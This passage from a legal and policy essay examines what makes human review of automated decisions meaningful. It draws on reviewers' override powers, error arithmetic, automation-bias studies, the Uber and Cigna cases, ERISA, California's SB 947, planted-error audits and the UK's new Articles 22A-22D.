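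Many public ombudsmen can only recommend that a decision be changed. Public bodies usually follow their recommendations, partly because an ombudsman can publish a refusal and embarrass the body before parliament. A recruiter's private note to a hiring manager carries no such pressure. The employer could add some by requiring the manager to read the file, decide within two weeks and give the applicant written reasons for rejecting the recommendation. The recruiter and the manager would then share the authority to overturn the decision. Colorado's definition requires one individual to have both the power and the evidence, so under that law the manager would have to count as the reviewer and meet the conditions personally. Quebec's looser wording could probably accommodate the split. If the manager has no duty to look at the case, the only person who can overturn the decision does not know the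 facts, and the applicant has only made a complaint.

A reviewer who may correct data but not change the cut-off is harder to classify. If the software recorded a two-month gap as two years, the recruiter can fix the entry and run the software again. The applicant's score might rise from 54 to 63, enough to get her the interview. The recruiter needs no further power to fix this kind of error. If the gap really was two years, there is nothing to correct, and the applicant's objection is that the software gives it too much weight. The Colorado act treats these two complaints separately. Its right to correct personal data expressly excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so she could challenge the score of 54 only through the separate right to review.

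For that, the recruiter needs only the power to invite one applicant despite her score of 54, not the power to move the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 would change the outcome for everybody with a score in between, and that decision belongs to the manager who supervises the system. An employer's concern about fairness to other people with the same score is a reason to record the ground for each exception and apply it to anyone else who raises it, but it does not justify denying the reviewer the power to make exceptions.

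The last case is a fixed rule that leaves no discretion. Suppose the job is driving a lorry, the law requires a particular licence, and the software rejects everyone who lacks it. A reviewer cannot lawfully let an applicant without that licence start work. But the reviewer can still check whether she has the licence, whether the software read her form correctly, and whether the rule covers this vehicle, and should be able to overturn the rejection if there was a mistake on any of these points. When nobody disputes the facts, the reviewer can only confirm and explain the rejection, and an applicant who thinks the rule is unjust has to take that up with whoever made it.

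A rule that the law imposes on the deployer can limit the reviewer, but a rule that the deployer chose for itself should not. If an employer could refuse an interview to everyone scoring below 60 and tell reviewers that they cannot make exceptions, any deployer could abolish the right to review through its own policy. In English public law, the House of Lords held in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971) that an authority with discretion may adopt a policy, provided it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. That doctrine binds public bodies and not private employers, but it suggests that this distinction could work for both.

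### When overrides add errors

Huq objects to human review on the grounds that people who can correct a machine's errors can also add new ones. This objection applies most strongly to reviewers who can overturn decisions, because a reviewer without that power cannot make the outcome worse.

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers then check all 1,000, correcting 40 of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturning 45 of the 900 right ones. Errors rise from 100 to 100 − 40 + 45 = 105, so the reviews have cost a good deal of money and made the decisions slightly less accurate overall.

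These reviewers are not obviously incompetent. They changed 40% of the wrong decisions and only 5% of the right ones, which means they were eight times as likely to change a decision if it was wrong. They still lost ground because right decisions outnumbered wrong ones by nine to one. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong ones that reviewers fix and *s* the share of right ones that they spoil, errors fall only when

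*e* × *f* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

With 10% of decisions wrong, *f* has to be more than nine times *s*. If better software cut the error rate to 1%, *f* would have to be more than ninety-nine times *s*. Reviewers who reduced errors under a poor system can therefore increase them under a good one, even if they are just as skilled as before.

A right to review usually covers only refusals, since people rarely appeal against decisions in their favour. To see how this changes the calculation, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 decisions were refusals and that the reviewers are as accurate as before.

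| Decisions reviewed | Wrong among them | Fixed | Spoiled | Total errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 300 refusals, 60 of them wrong | 60 | 24 | 12 | 88 |
| 300 refusals, 20 of them wrong | 20 | 8 | 14 | 106 |
| 100 of the 300 refusals, on request, 40 of them wrong | 40 | 16 | 3 | 87 |

Reviewing only refusals helps when the software's mistakes are mostly wrongful refusals, as in the second row, but not when they are mostly wrongful approvals, as in the third. The last row shows what happens to the second row's refusals if people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review. The reviewers handle a third of the files and do slightly better overall, though they leave 44 wrongful refusals in place, compared with 36 under the full check.

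The kind of error that reviewers add also depends on which decisions they check. If they check every decision, they wrongly refuse some people who had been accepted and never asked for a review. If they check only refusals, the only errors they can add are undeserved acceptances. An employer with room for one more interview loses an hour to such an error, while a lender could make a loan that the borrower cannot repay. A count of errors gives them all equal weight, although they differ in how much harm they do.

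The evidence on how often overrides are right in practice is mostly discouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking recent events.

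The closest evidence on hiring is an older study, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, and those who appeared to do so more often, choosing from similar applicants, hired people who left sooner. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, and a firm might reasonably want managers to weigh other things, but it is hard to argue that these managers were mostly spotting talent the test had missed.

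Other studies found that people did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault sometimes caused the software to show staff a wrong risk score. The staff did not know which scores were wrong, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the details of the call and the family's records. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found, in a randomised trial at a Wisconsin court, that showing a judge risk scores did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate.

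*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and helps to explain the mixed results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. AI systems have improved a lot since most of these experiments, so human overrides are probably even less likely to help in routine cases now.

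None of these studies observed appeals. Their subjects saw a recommendation before deciding, and usually had no letter from the affected person explaining what the machine had got wrong. Reviewers on appeal have more information, and the cases they see contain more errors. Both differences should raise the share of overrides that are good, but they may not raise it enough. A deployer could check by having a second reviewer independently decide a sample of appeals.

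If the sample came out badly, the employer would do better to repair whichever other part of the reviewers' authority is weak than to take away their power to overturn decisions. If it removed that power, it would still be paying people to read letters but would fix none of the 100 errors. It could instead give reviewers more time or a fuller file, or choose them for their record, since the best judges in the bail study far outperformed the rest. It could also require reviewers to name the fact or mistake that justifies each override, which would discourage changes made on a hunch.

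Colorado's adopted rules could encourage a less useful practice. Staney lists a decision that was "not consistent with" the software's output among the evidence an employer can offer to show that a person really made the first decision. Never departing from the score does look suspicious, but an employer could satisfy such a test by having recruiters overrule the software now and then, whether or not it was wrong.

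## Whether review in good faith is enough

Suppose the employer gives its recruiter full authority to overturn rejections. The recruiter has nothing against the applicant and wants to get her case right. The recruiter sees her score of 54 at the top of the screen, reads her letter, finds her account of the gap a little thin and confirms the rejection. A colleague who read the same file without the score might have invited her to an interview.

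This is a good-faith review, meaning a review by someone who honestly tries to reach the right answer, whatever the quality of the method or the result. Whether it should satisfy the law depends on which of these standards the law applies to reviewers:

- Honesty means that the reviewer intends to be fair. A recruiter who confirms the rejection to keep the job open for a friend is dishonest, even after reading every page.
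- Diligence means that the reviewer examines the evidence. A fair-minded recruiter who never opens the letter falls short.
- Independence means that the reviewer decides without deferring to the first result or to superiors. A recruiter who reads everything but gives the score the benefit of the doubt is diligent without being independent.

To be fully independent of the first result, a reviewer must conduct a fresh review, deciding the case anew and giving the first decision no weight. In a deferential review, the reviewer asks only whether the first decision was reasonable, and a rejection based on a score of 54 when the cut-off is 60 will usually look reasonable.

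### The case for honesty alone

One argument for requiring only honesty from reviewers is that the rule is workable. An employer can tell its recruiters in one sentence to be fair, and they will know what it means. A rule on diligence has to specify what they must read and how carefully, and any such requirement will be too much for a simple case and too little for a hard one.

Requiring only that the review be honest also leaves the judgement to the employer, who knows better than a judge whether a two-year career gap matters in a job where the tools change every few months. If a court could set aside a rejection because an honest recruiter gave the gap too much weight, the court would in effect be choosing the employer's staff.

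Courts also have long experience judging good faith. In American insurance law, a policyholder can sue an insurer for handling a claim in bad faith. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) reports that a common test is whether the insurer's duty to pay was "fairly debatable". Many states also require evidence that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing to pay, or recklessly disregarded that possibility. An insurer that honestly misjudges a difficult claim still owes the benefit, but usually no extra damages.

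These are good reasons not to punish honest reviewers for their mistakes, but weaker reasons for leaving the mistakes in place. An applicant who asks for a review wants the right answer and doesn't need a finding that anybody behaved badly. Courts have drawn this distinction in cases that involved no software. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer had disappeared from an oil tanker, and BP concluded that he had killed himself, so it denied his widow a death benefit. Nobody accused BP of dishonesty. The UK Supreme Court still ruled for the widow, by three votes to two, because BP needed stronger evidence to reasonably reach such a serious conclusion.

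### How an honest reviewer goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Schwarcz also describes two related habits. Reviewers anchor on a score, so their own estimates move towards it even when they consciously try to discount it. They also tend to agree with the machine because doing so is less work, since a recruiter who overturns a rejection has to find reasons, take personal responsibility and often fill in a form. A recruiter influenced in these ways can still believe they reviewed the case carefully and fairly, so they will be telling the truth when they say the review was honest.

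Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The radiologists had no motive to get a scan wrong, yet the least experienced classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

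Reminding reviewers of their responsibility may not help much. In *Check the Box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues had people shortlist job applicants using an AI dashboard. Participants who learned that the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make better choices. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect, which the researchers had not expected.

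Not every study finds that people trust machines too much. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring about reviews, because people may rely on whatever recommendation they are given. If so, a recruiter who re-examines a colleague's decision needs as much protection from the influence of the first result as one who re-examines an algorithm's score.

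Better software could make honest reviewers less careful. A recruiter who has checked two hundred rejections and found nothing wrong has little reason to look hard at the next one, and for most files a quick look is a sensible use of time. But the rare applicant rejected by mistake gets the same quick look.

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias but does little about it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the company that makes the software, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it and has organisational causes that the provider does not control. A vendor can put a warning on a recruiter's screen, but it cannot give the recruiter more time, and a recruiter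 who is aware of the bias can still be subject to it.

Automation bias would also be difficult to prove in court. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that proving it requires identifying the unbiased, correct outcome, which is hard or impossible for many decisions. The rejected applicant would have to show that the recruiter would have decided differently without the score, but the recruiter decided only once and with the score in view. She might do better with statistics on how the recruiter handled hundreds of other files, but only the employer has those. A legal standard based on what the reviewer did and how the employer set up the review is much easier to apply than one based on what went on in the reviewer's head.

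### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach in April 2023, when it ruled on the same day in two cases against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. One of the Uber cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that two members of a specialist team then examined the facts under internal protocols and had to agree before closing an account. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

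According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain to the appeal court how the two employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. It held that the decisions about these three drivers were based solely on automated processing and breached Article 22 of the GDPR. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* summarises the court's view of the human reviews as "only a symbolic act".

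Uber lost because it could not show what the team had done. The burden of producing evidence therefore fell on the company, which held the records, and not on drivers, who could not see them. The court did not need to find that anyone on the team was dishonest, and its members may well have wanted to treat every driver fairly.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is decent evidence of diligence, because the interviewer hears at least something that was not in the software's data. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the interviewer can listen and then still follow the software's recommendation. A company could meet this test with little effort by phoning every driver, without otherwise changing how it reviews decisions.

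WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes the Ola case as a dispute over information, in which drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and the allocation of rides. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the court in the Uber and Ola cases treated ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings, fraud scores and account closures as automated decisions. Software makes decisions like these so often that even a willing employee could not consider each one.

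Uber's disputes continued after the ruling. Eurofound records €584,000 in penalties against the company in October 2023 for failing to comply. In 2026 WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers, brought a collective claim that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also breach Article 22. CNIL's *Automated decisions* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million the same year, partly for closing accounts without human involvement.

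### Cigna's doctors

An extreme example of quick review comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system at the insurer Cigna that flagged claims whose diagnosis and treatment codes did not match. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in large batches without opening patients' files. Over two months they denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna has defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures.

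A doctor who signed these batches could have honestly believed that a mismatch between two codes put a claim outside the policy, and that signing the list was therefore fair to everyone on it. But Schwarcz notes that a mismatch does not always mean that treatment was unnecessary, because some patients' circumstances justify an unusual treatment. The doctors could not learn of those circumstances in 1.2 seconds. Their honesty protected patients only from denials the doctors knew were wrong, and they had not looked at anything that would show which ones were.

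Patients filed a class action against Cigna in July 2023, and others sued UnitedHealth and Humana later that year over a different algorithm. California, Nebraska, Texas and Washington have since passed laws on the use of algorithms in health coverage, and several of these laws require a physician or other health professional to take part in certain denials. Schwarcz finds that none of the physician-review laws specifies how long the reviewer must spend, what the reviewer must read, whether the reviewer is free to depart from the algorithm, or how anyone would check.

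Federal rules have the same gap. In April 2023 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, required private Medicare plans to have a physician or other suitable professional review denials made on medical grounds, and told the plans to account for each patient's circumstances. Its later guidance clarified only that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a denial. Schwarcz thinks Cigna's 1.2-second reviews might technically satisfy that standard. Qualified doctors were already signing Cigna's denials, so a rule about who must sign would have changed little.

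### Rules that ask for more than honesty

The US Department of Labor's rules for employee benefit plans under ERISA, a 1974 federal law, most clearly require independence. When a member of a health or disability plan appeals against a refusal, the plan must hold a review that "does not afford deference to the initial adverse benefit determination". The reviewer cannot be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate. They must consider everything the member sends in, whether or not the plan had it the first time, and consult a suitably trained health professional on medical questions. Related rules bar plans from basing the pay or promotion of the people who decide claims on how likely they are to support a denial.

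Telling a reviewer to give the first decision no weight does not stop it from influencing them, because they have usually seen it and cannot forget it. The rules on subordinates and pay are more dependable because an auditor can check an organisation chart or a bonus scheme. If the job applicant had rights like these, the employer would have to send her letter to a recruiter who does not report to the manager responsible for the first decision, and could not reward that recruiter for confirming scores.

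ERISA combines this demanding standard with weak remedies. It governs the health insurance of more than 150 million people, and according to Schwarcz it lets them recover the benefits they were due but no damages for how the plan handled the claim. It also blocks the bad-faith suits that state law would otherwise allow. If a plan's terms give it discretion, judges often defer to its final decision, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989). The internal appeal may therefore be the last time anyone has to look at a disability claim afresh.

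English public law mainly requires diligence. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an education minister had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessors' plan for comprehensive schools because he had concluded that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". A council officer who confirms a benefit refusal without finding out what the software measured could fail this test even in good faith. But the duty is light, since courts largely let the decision maker choose how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority would have thought it knew enough. Like the rule in *British Oxygen*, it also binds only public bodies.

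Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, wants American courts to judge private insurers by their procedure as well. In almost every state, a policyholder who seeks damages for a bad process must at least show that the insurer's decision was also wrong. Schwarcz proposes that courts give procedural failures much more weight and treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human oversight as strong evidence of "procedural bad faith". Some states could then allow a claim even if the denial was correct, while others could treat such a process as initial evidence that the insurer was reckless.

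He argues for compensating even someone who received the correct answer, because the process itself can injure. A person whom nobody considered has lost the chance to be heard, when they may be ill or have just lost their home. He finds a precedent in *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018), where the Supreme Court held that a miscalculated sentencing range ordinarily warrants correction even though the judge could impose the same sentence again. The range matters because it influences the sentence the judge chooses, much as a score influences a recruiter's decision.

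Schwarcz acknowledges that premiums might rise and that the new doctrine would make class actions easier, because every customer whose claim went through the same system would raise the same questions. He also acknowledges that human review could make decisions less accurate when reviewers reject correct outputs. He replies that insurers could let software approve claims by itself and save careful review for denials, and that fairer treatment may be worth some extra cost. The second reply depends on the size of that cost, which he does not estimate.

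The hardest objection concerns how a court would recognise a meaningful review. Schwarcz accepts that whether a review is meaningful depends on how the reviewer thinks, which nobody can regulate directly, and that every substitute for regulating it has a flaw. Staff may wait until a minimum review time has passed. A requirement to open the file does not ensure that anyone reads it, and generative AI can write the paperwork. He expects courts to identify the worst cases and work out the rest gradually. That seems realistic for a review that lasts something like 1.2 seconds, but less so for a recruiter who spends ten minutes on a letter and defers to the score anyway.

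### California's SB 947

California has tried to write a standard of diligence into employment law. Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal, so it would not help the job applicant. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described the bill as requiring "human oversight and verification", but it requires less verification than earlier drafts did.

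The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must direct a human to "corroborate the decision". The reviewer may use the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files or interviews. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, files and interviews. That is prudent advice, but the law does not require it, because the reviewer may use the system's data instead.

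In June 2026 the bill required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The requirement was still in the bill on 23 June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), but it is not in the enacted text.

The difference between a good-faith review and an independent investigation matters most when the data are wrong. The labour committee's analysis mentions a California software developer whom an automated system dismissed because of an error in its data. The system cut off his access to the office and his workstation, and he lost three weeks' pay before the company corrected the mistake. A reviewer who checked the dismissal against the same data could have confirmed it in good faith. An independent investigation would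 probably have included a call to his manager.

SB 947 followed SB 7, which the governor vetoed in 2025. Under the July 2025 draft, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), a worker had 30 days to appeal, and the employer had 14 business days to answer. The reviewer could not have taken part in the original decision, had to evaluate all the evidence objectively, and needed enough authority, discretion and resources to do so, as well as the power to overturn the decision. If the worker won, the employer had 21 business days to correct the decision, which for a dismissed worker meant reinstatement at the same pay and on the same schedule.

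Legislators had removed this appeal process before the governor vetoed the bill. The version that the California Legislature passed in September 2025 has no appeal, as the law firm Fisher Phillips noted at the time in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, the governor's concerns included the bill's "unfocused" notification rules.

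| Version | What a human must do before the decision | Appeal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7, July 2025 draft | investigate and compile supporting information | to an uninvolved reviewer with authority to overturn |
| SB 7, as passed and vetoed | review the output and any other relevant information | none |
| SB 947, June 2026 draft | conduct an "independent investigation" | none |
| SB 947, as enacted | "corroborate the decision", if need be from the same data | none |

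The enacted law does have two useful features. First, if the employer cannot corroborate the system's output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee. Second, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach to Uber, which had to account for what its reviewers did.

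Few people outside ordinary employment will benefit. The amendments shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed the closing of app accounts ("deactivation") from the main duties, which probably excludes most drivers like those who sued Uber. Legislators also dropped an express right for workers to sue, so enforcement rests with the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had argued in June that the bill would impose heavy compliance costs and expose small employers to litigation over any misstep. An independent investigation of every warning would indeed be expensive, but this objection is weaker for dismissals, which are rarer and do more harm.

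### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An employer can test whether its reviewers are diligent by placing files with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Similarly, airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether the screeners notice.

Suppose the employer plants 50 errors and its recruiters catch 15. Their detection rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%. The reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change, cannot reveal this. Imagine two employers whose recruiters each review 1,000 rejections and reverse 60 of them, a reversal rate of 6%:

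| | Wrong rejections | Caught and reversed | Detection rate | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 60 | 60 | 100% | 0 |
| Second employer | 200 | 60 | 30% | 140 |

The first employer has good software and excellent reviewers, while the second has neither. Schwarcz makes the same point about override rates. A low rate is equally consistent with an accurate algorithm and with a reviewer who has stopped challenging it.

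The example assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct rejection. Real reviewers sometimes do, so the employer should also plant files in which the rejection was right. If *r* is the reversal rate, and *f* and *s* are again the shares of wrong rejections fixed and right ones spoiled, the share that were wrong to begin with is

*e* = (*r* − *s*) ÷ (*f* − *s*).

If reviewers reverse 6% of all rejections, catch 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 2% of the right ones, then *e*, the share of rejections that are wrong, is (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ (0.30 − 0.02), or about 14%. The employer can then estimate how many mistakes its reviews miss, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

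To build a planted file, the employer could copy an old application, change the name, and alter one fact in the software's record. For instance, it could enter a two-month gap as two years but leave the applicant's CV correct. The file would then join the queue with a plausible letter asking for a review. Factual errors like this avoid the problem that Laux and Ruschemeier raise, because nobody disputes the right answer. However, they do not test whether recruiters give too much weight to a genuine two-year gap, which is a question on which reasonable people may disagree.

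A different test measures independence. The employer randomly assigns recruiters to two groups, gives both groups the same files, and shows the score to only one group. If the group that sees the score confirms 80% of the rejections and the other group confirms 60%, the score accounts for the 20-point difference. Recruiters who don't see the score still know that an application was rejected if they are handling an appeal. The employer could hide that too by mixing in some applications that the software accepted.

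These tests have limits. Fifty errors is a small sample, and if reviewers catch 15 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Recruiters who know they are being tested may read more carefully for a week. People also tend to miss things they rarely see, so a queue with many planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are on an ordinary day. A few planted files every month, without warning, would give a more accurate figure than one large exercise a year.

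Regulators could ask for these figures. The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. If the participating national authorities ask employers only whether a person reviews rejections, nearly all will be able to say yes, and most will be sincere. If the authorities asked for the detection rate and the files behind it, employers would find it much harder to answer with a written policy.

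## When review happens and whom it reaches

A recruiter who catches every planted error still helps only the applicants whose files the recruiter reviews. The law can require a person to take part before a decision takes effect, or it can let software decide and give the affected person a right to ask for a review. The employer in the example would either have someone read each application before a rejection email goes out, or send the emails automatically and read the letters from applicants who ask for a review.

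### What each design costs

Checking every rejection before it is issued takes much more time than reviewing only the ones people contest. An employer that rejects 20,000 people a year and spends six minutes on each needs 2,000 hours, which is more than one full-time job. If 2% of those people ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the employer needs about 133 hours. An employer that must check everyone will be tempted to cut the six minutes to six seconds, and Cigna's batches of denials show how cursory such checks can become. A recruiter who checks before the decision is issued also sees only what the software saw. An applicant with a career gap, for example, doesn't yet know that it is a problem and has had no reason to explain it.

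Review on request is cheaper partly because it shifts work to the applicant. She has to find out that she can ask for a review, then write the letter and wait for an answer, and the employer may fill the job in the meantime.

Waiting does the most harm when a decision cuts off someone's income. Suppose a ride-hailing platform's software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, and 100 of them are honest. An honest driver loses €100 for each day of suspension, and a dishonest one costs passengers €20 for each day on the road. If the platform checks every flagged driver, a person gets to each case in two days. If it checks only on request, 60 of the 100 honest drivers ask for a review, and answers take ten days. Suppose also that the reviewers make no mistakes.

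| Design | Cost to passengers | Income lost by honest drivers |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every flag before any suspension | €36,000 | none |
| The software suspends at once, and a person checks every case within two days | none | €20,000 |
| The software suspends at once, and a person checks on request | none | €60,000 for the 60 who ask, and €4,000 a day for the 40 who don't |

The design in the middle row, automatic review after the fact, takes as many staff hours as checking first. It is cheaper here only because most of the flagged drivers are guilty. If *q* is the share who are honest, each day of suspending before checking saves (1 − *q*) × €20 per flagged driver and costs *q* × €100. The saving equals the cost when *q* is one in six, and above that it is better to check first. Michigan's fraud software, which was wrong about 85% of the time, was far too inaccurate to justify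 acting before a person had reviewed the case.

These sums also make the middle row look better than it is, because they count a euro lost by a passenger the same as a euro lost by a driver. Thousands of passengers would share the €36,000 loss, while the €20,000 loss would fall on 100 drivers who may have rent to pay. The platform could fix this by repaying the honest drivers.

Unlike a delay in suspending a dishonest driver, a delay of a few days in rejecting a job applicant harms nobody. The case for letting software reject applicants before a person reviews the decision therefore rests almost entirely on the cost of staff.

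### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts without human involvement. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that this would be the second-largest GDPR fine, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The trade publication PPC Land put the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover; the legal maximum is 4%.

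Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. It temporarily suspended accounts when it suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent closure. According to CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the AP on the case, the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber had not told drivers enough about automated decisions and has since stopped the violations. In the 2023 Amsterdam case, by contrast, Uber could point to a team of reviewers, though the court found their work symbolic.

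Uber replied that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. Vimal (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* that Uber also told the trade site Just Auto that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent closures, which contradicts the AP's finding. It considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

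The AP's main charge concerns what happened before a suspension took effect, so a chance to dispute the suspension afterwards doesn't answer it. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, identify the lack of any human assessment at that stage as the decisive point. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions "first".

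The quality of Uber's later reviews would matter more if Uber could rely on an exception in Article 22, for instance by showing that automatic suspension was necessary for its contracts with drivers, because the article would then require human intervention on request as a safeguard. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* notes that the AP's announcement does not say whether Uber invoked an exception, and that the AP had not yet published the full decision. The European Data Protection Board's summary does not discuss review after deactivation either. There are no public figures on how often drivers asked for a review or how often they got their accounts back.

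The AP treated even temporary suspensions as significant decisions, because a driver whose account is blocked cannot earn. On that view, any platform that suspends drivers immediately and has a person check every case within two days would still need an exception, although this approach might harm honest drivers much less than review on request would.

The French drivers have been waiting since 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 of them. The case passed to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. The drivers receive none of the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

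For platform workers, the EU now requires both designs. Its 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The worker can then ask for a review, and Kaamel notes that the platform must in principle reply within two weeks. The directive seems to bar software from suspending a suspected fraudster until a person has reviewed the case, so passengers may bear some of the downside shown in the first row of the table.

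### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom has moved towards review on request. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

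- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", in the words of *Data protection and privacy*, the relevant part of the Act. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.
- Article 22B keeps a restriction on significant decisions that use especially sensitive data. Software can make these alone only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest.
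- Article 22C requires safeguards for all other significant automated decisions as well. The deployer must give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

This is a large change for the employer with forty applicants. Under EU rules, it has to show that it needed to let software reject people without human involvement. Under UK rules, it can generally let software do this if it tells applicants and has someone available to answer them. A ride-hailing company that closed accounts over low ratings today would also be judged differently in London than in Amsterdam. The UK regulator would ask whether drivers knew about the decision and could get a person to look at it, so reviews like those Uber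 mentions would be central to the company's defence.

Critics objected, in a briefing published by UK Parliament while the bill was in committee, that the bill removed the existing right for every decision that did not use sensitive data. They also warned that it would let ministers redefine central concepts. The government could use that power to make the test of human involvement stricter, or to loosen it, for example by counting a thirty-second glance as meaningful.

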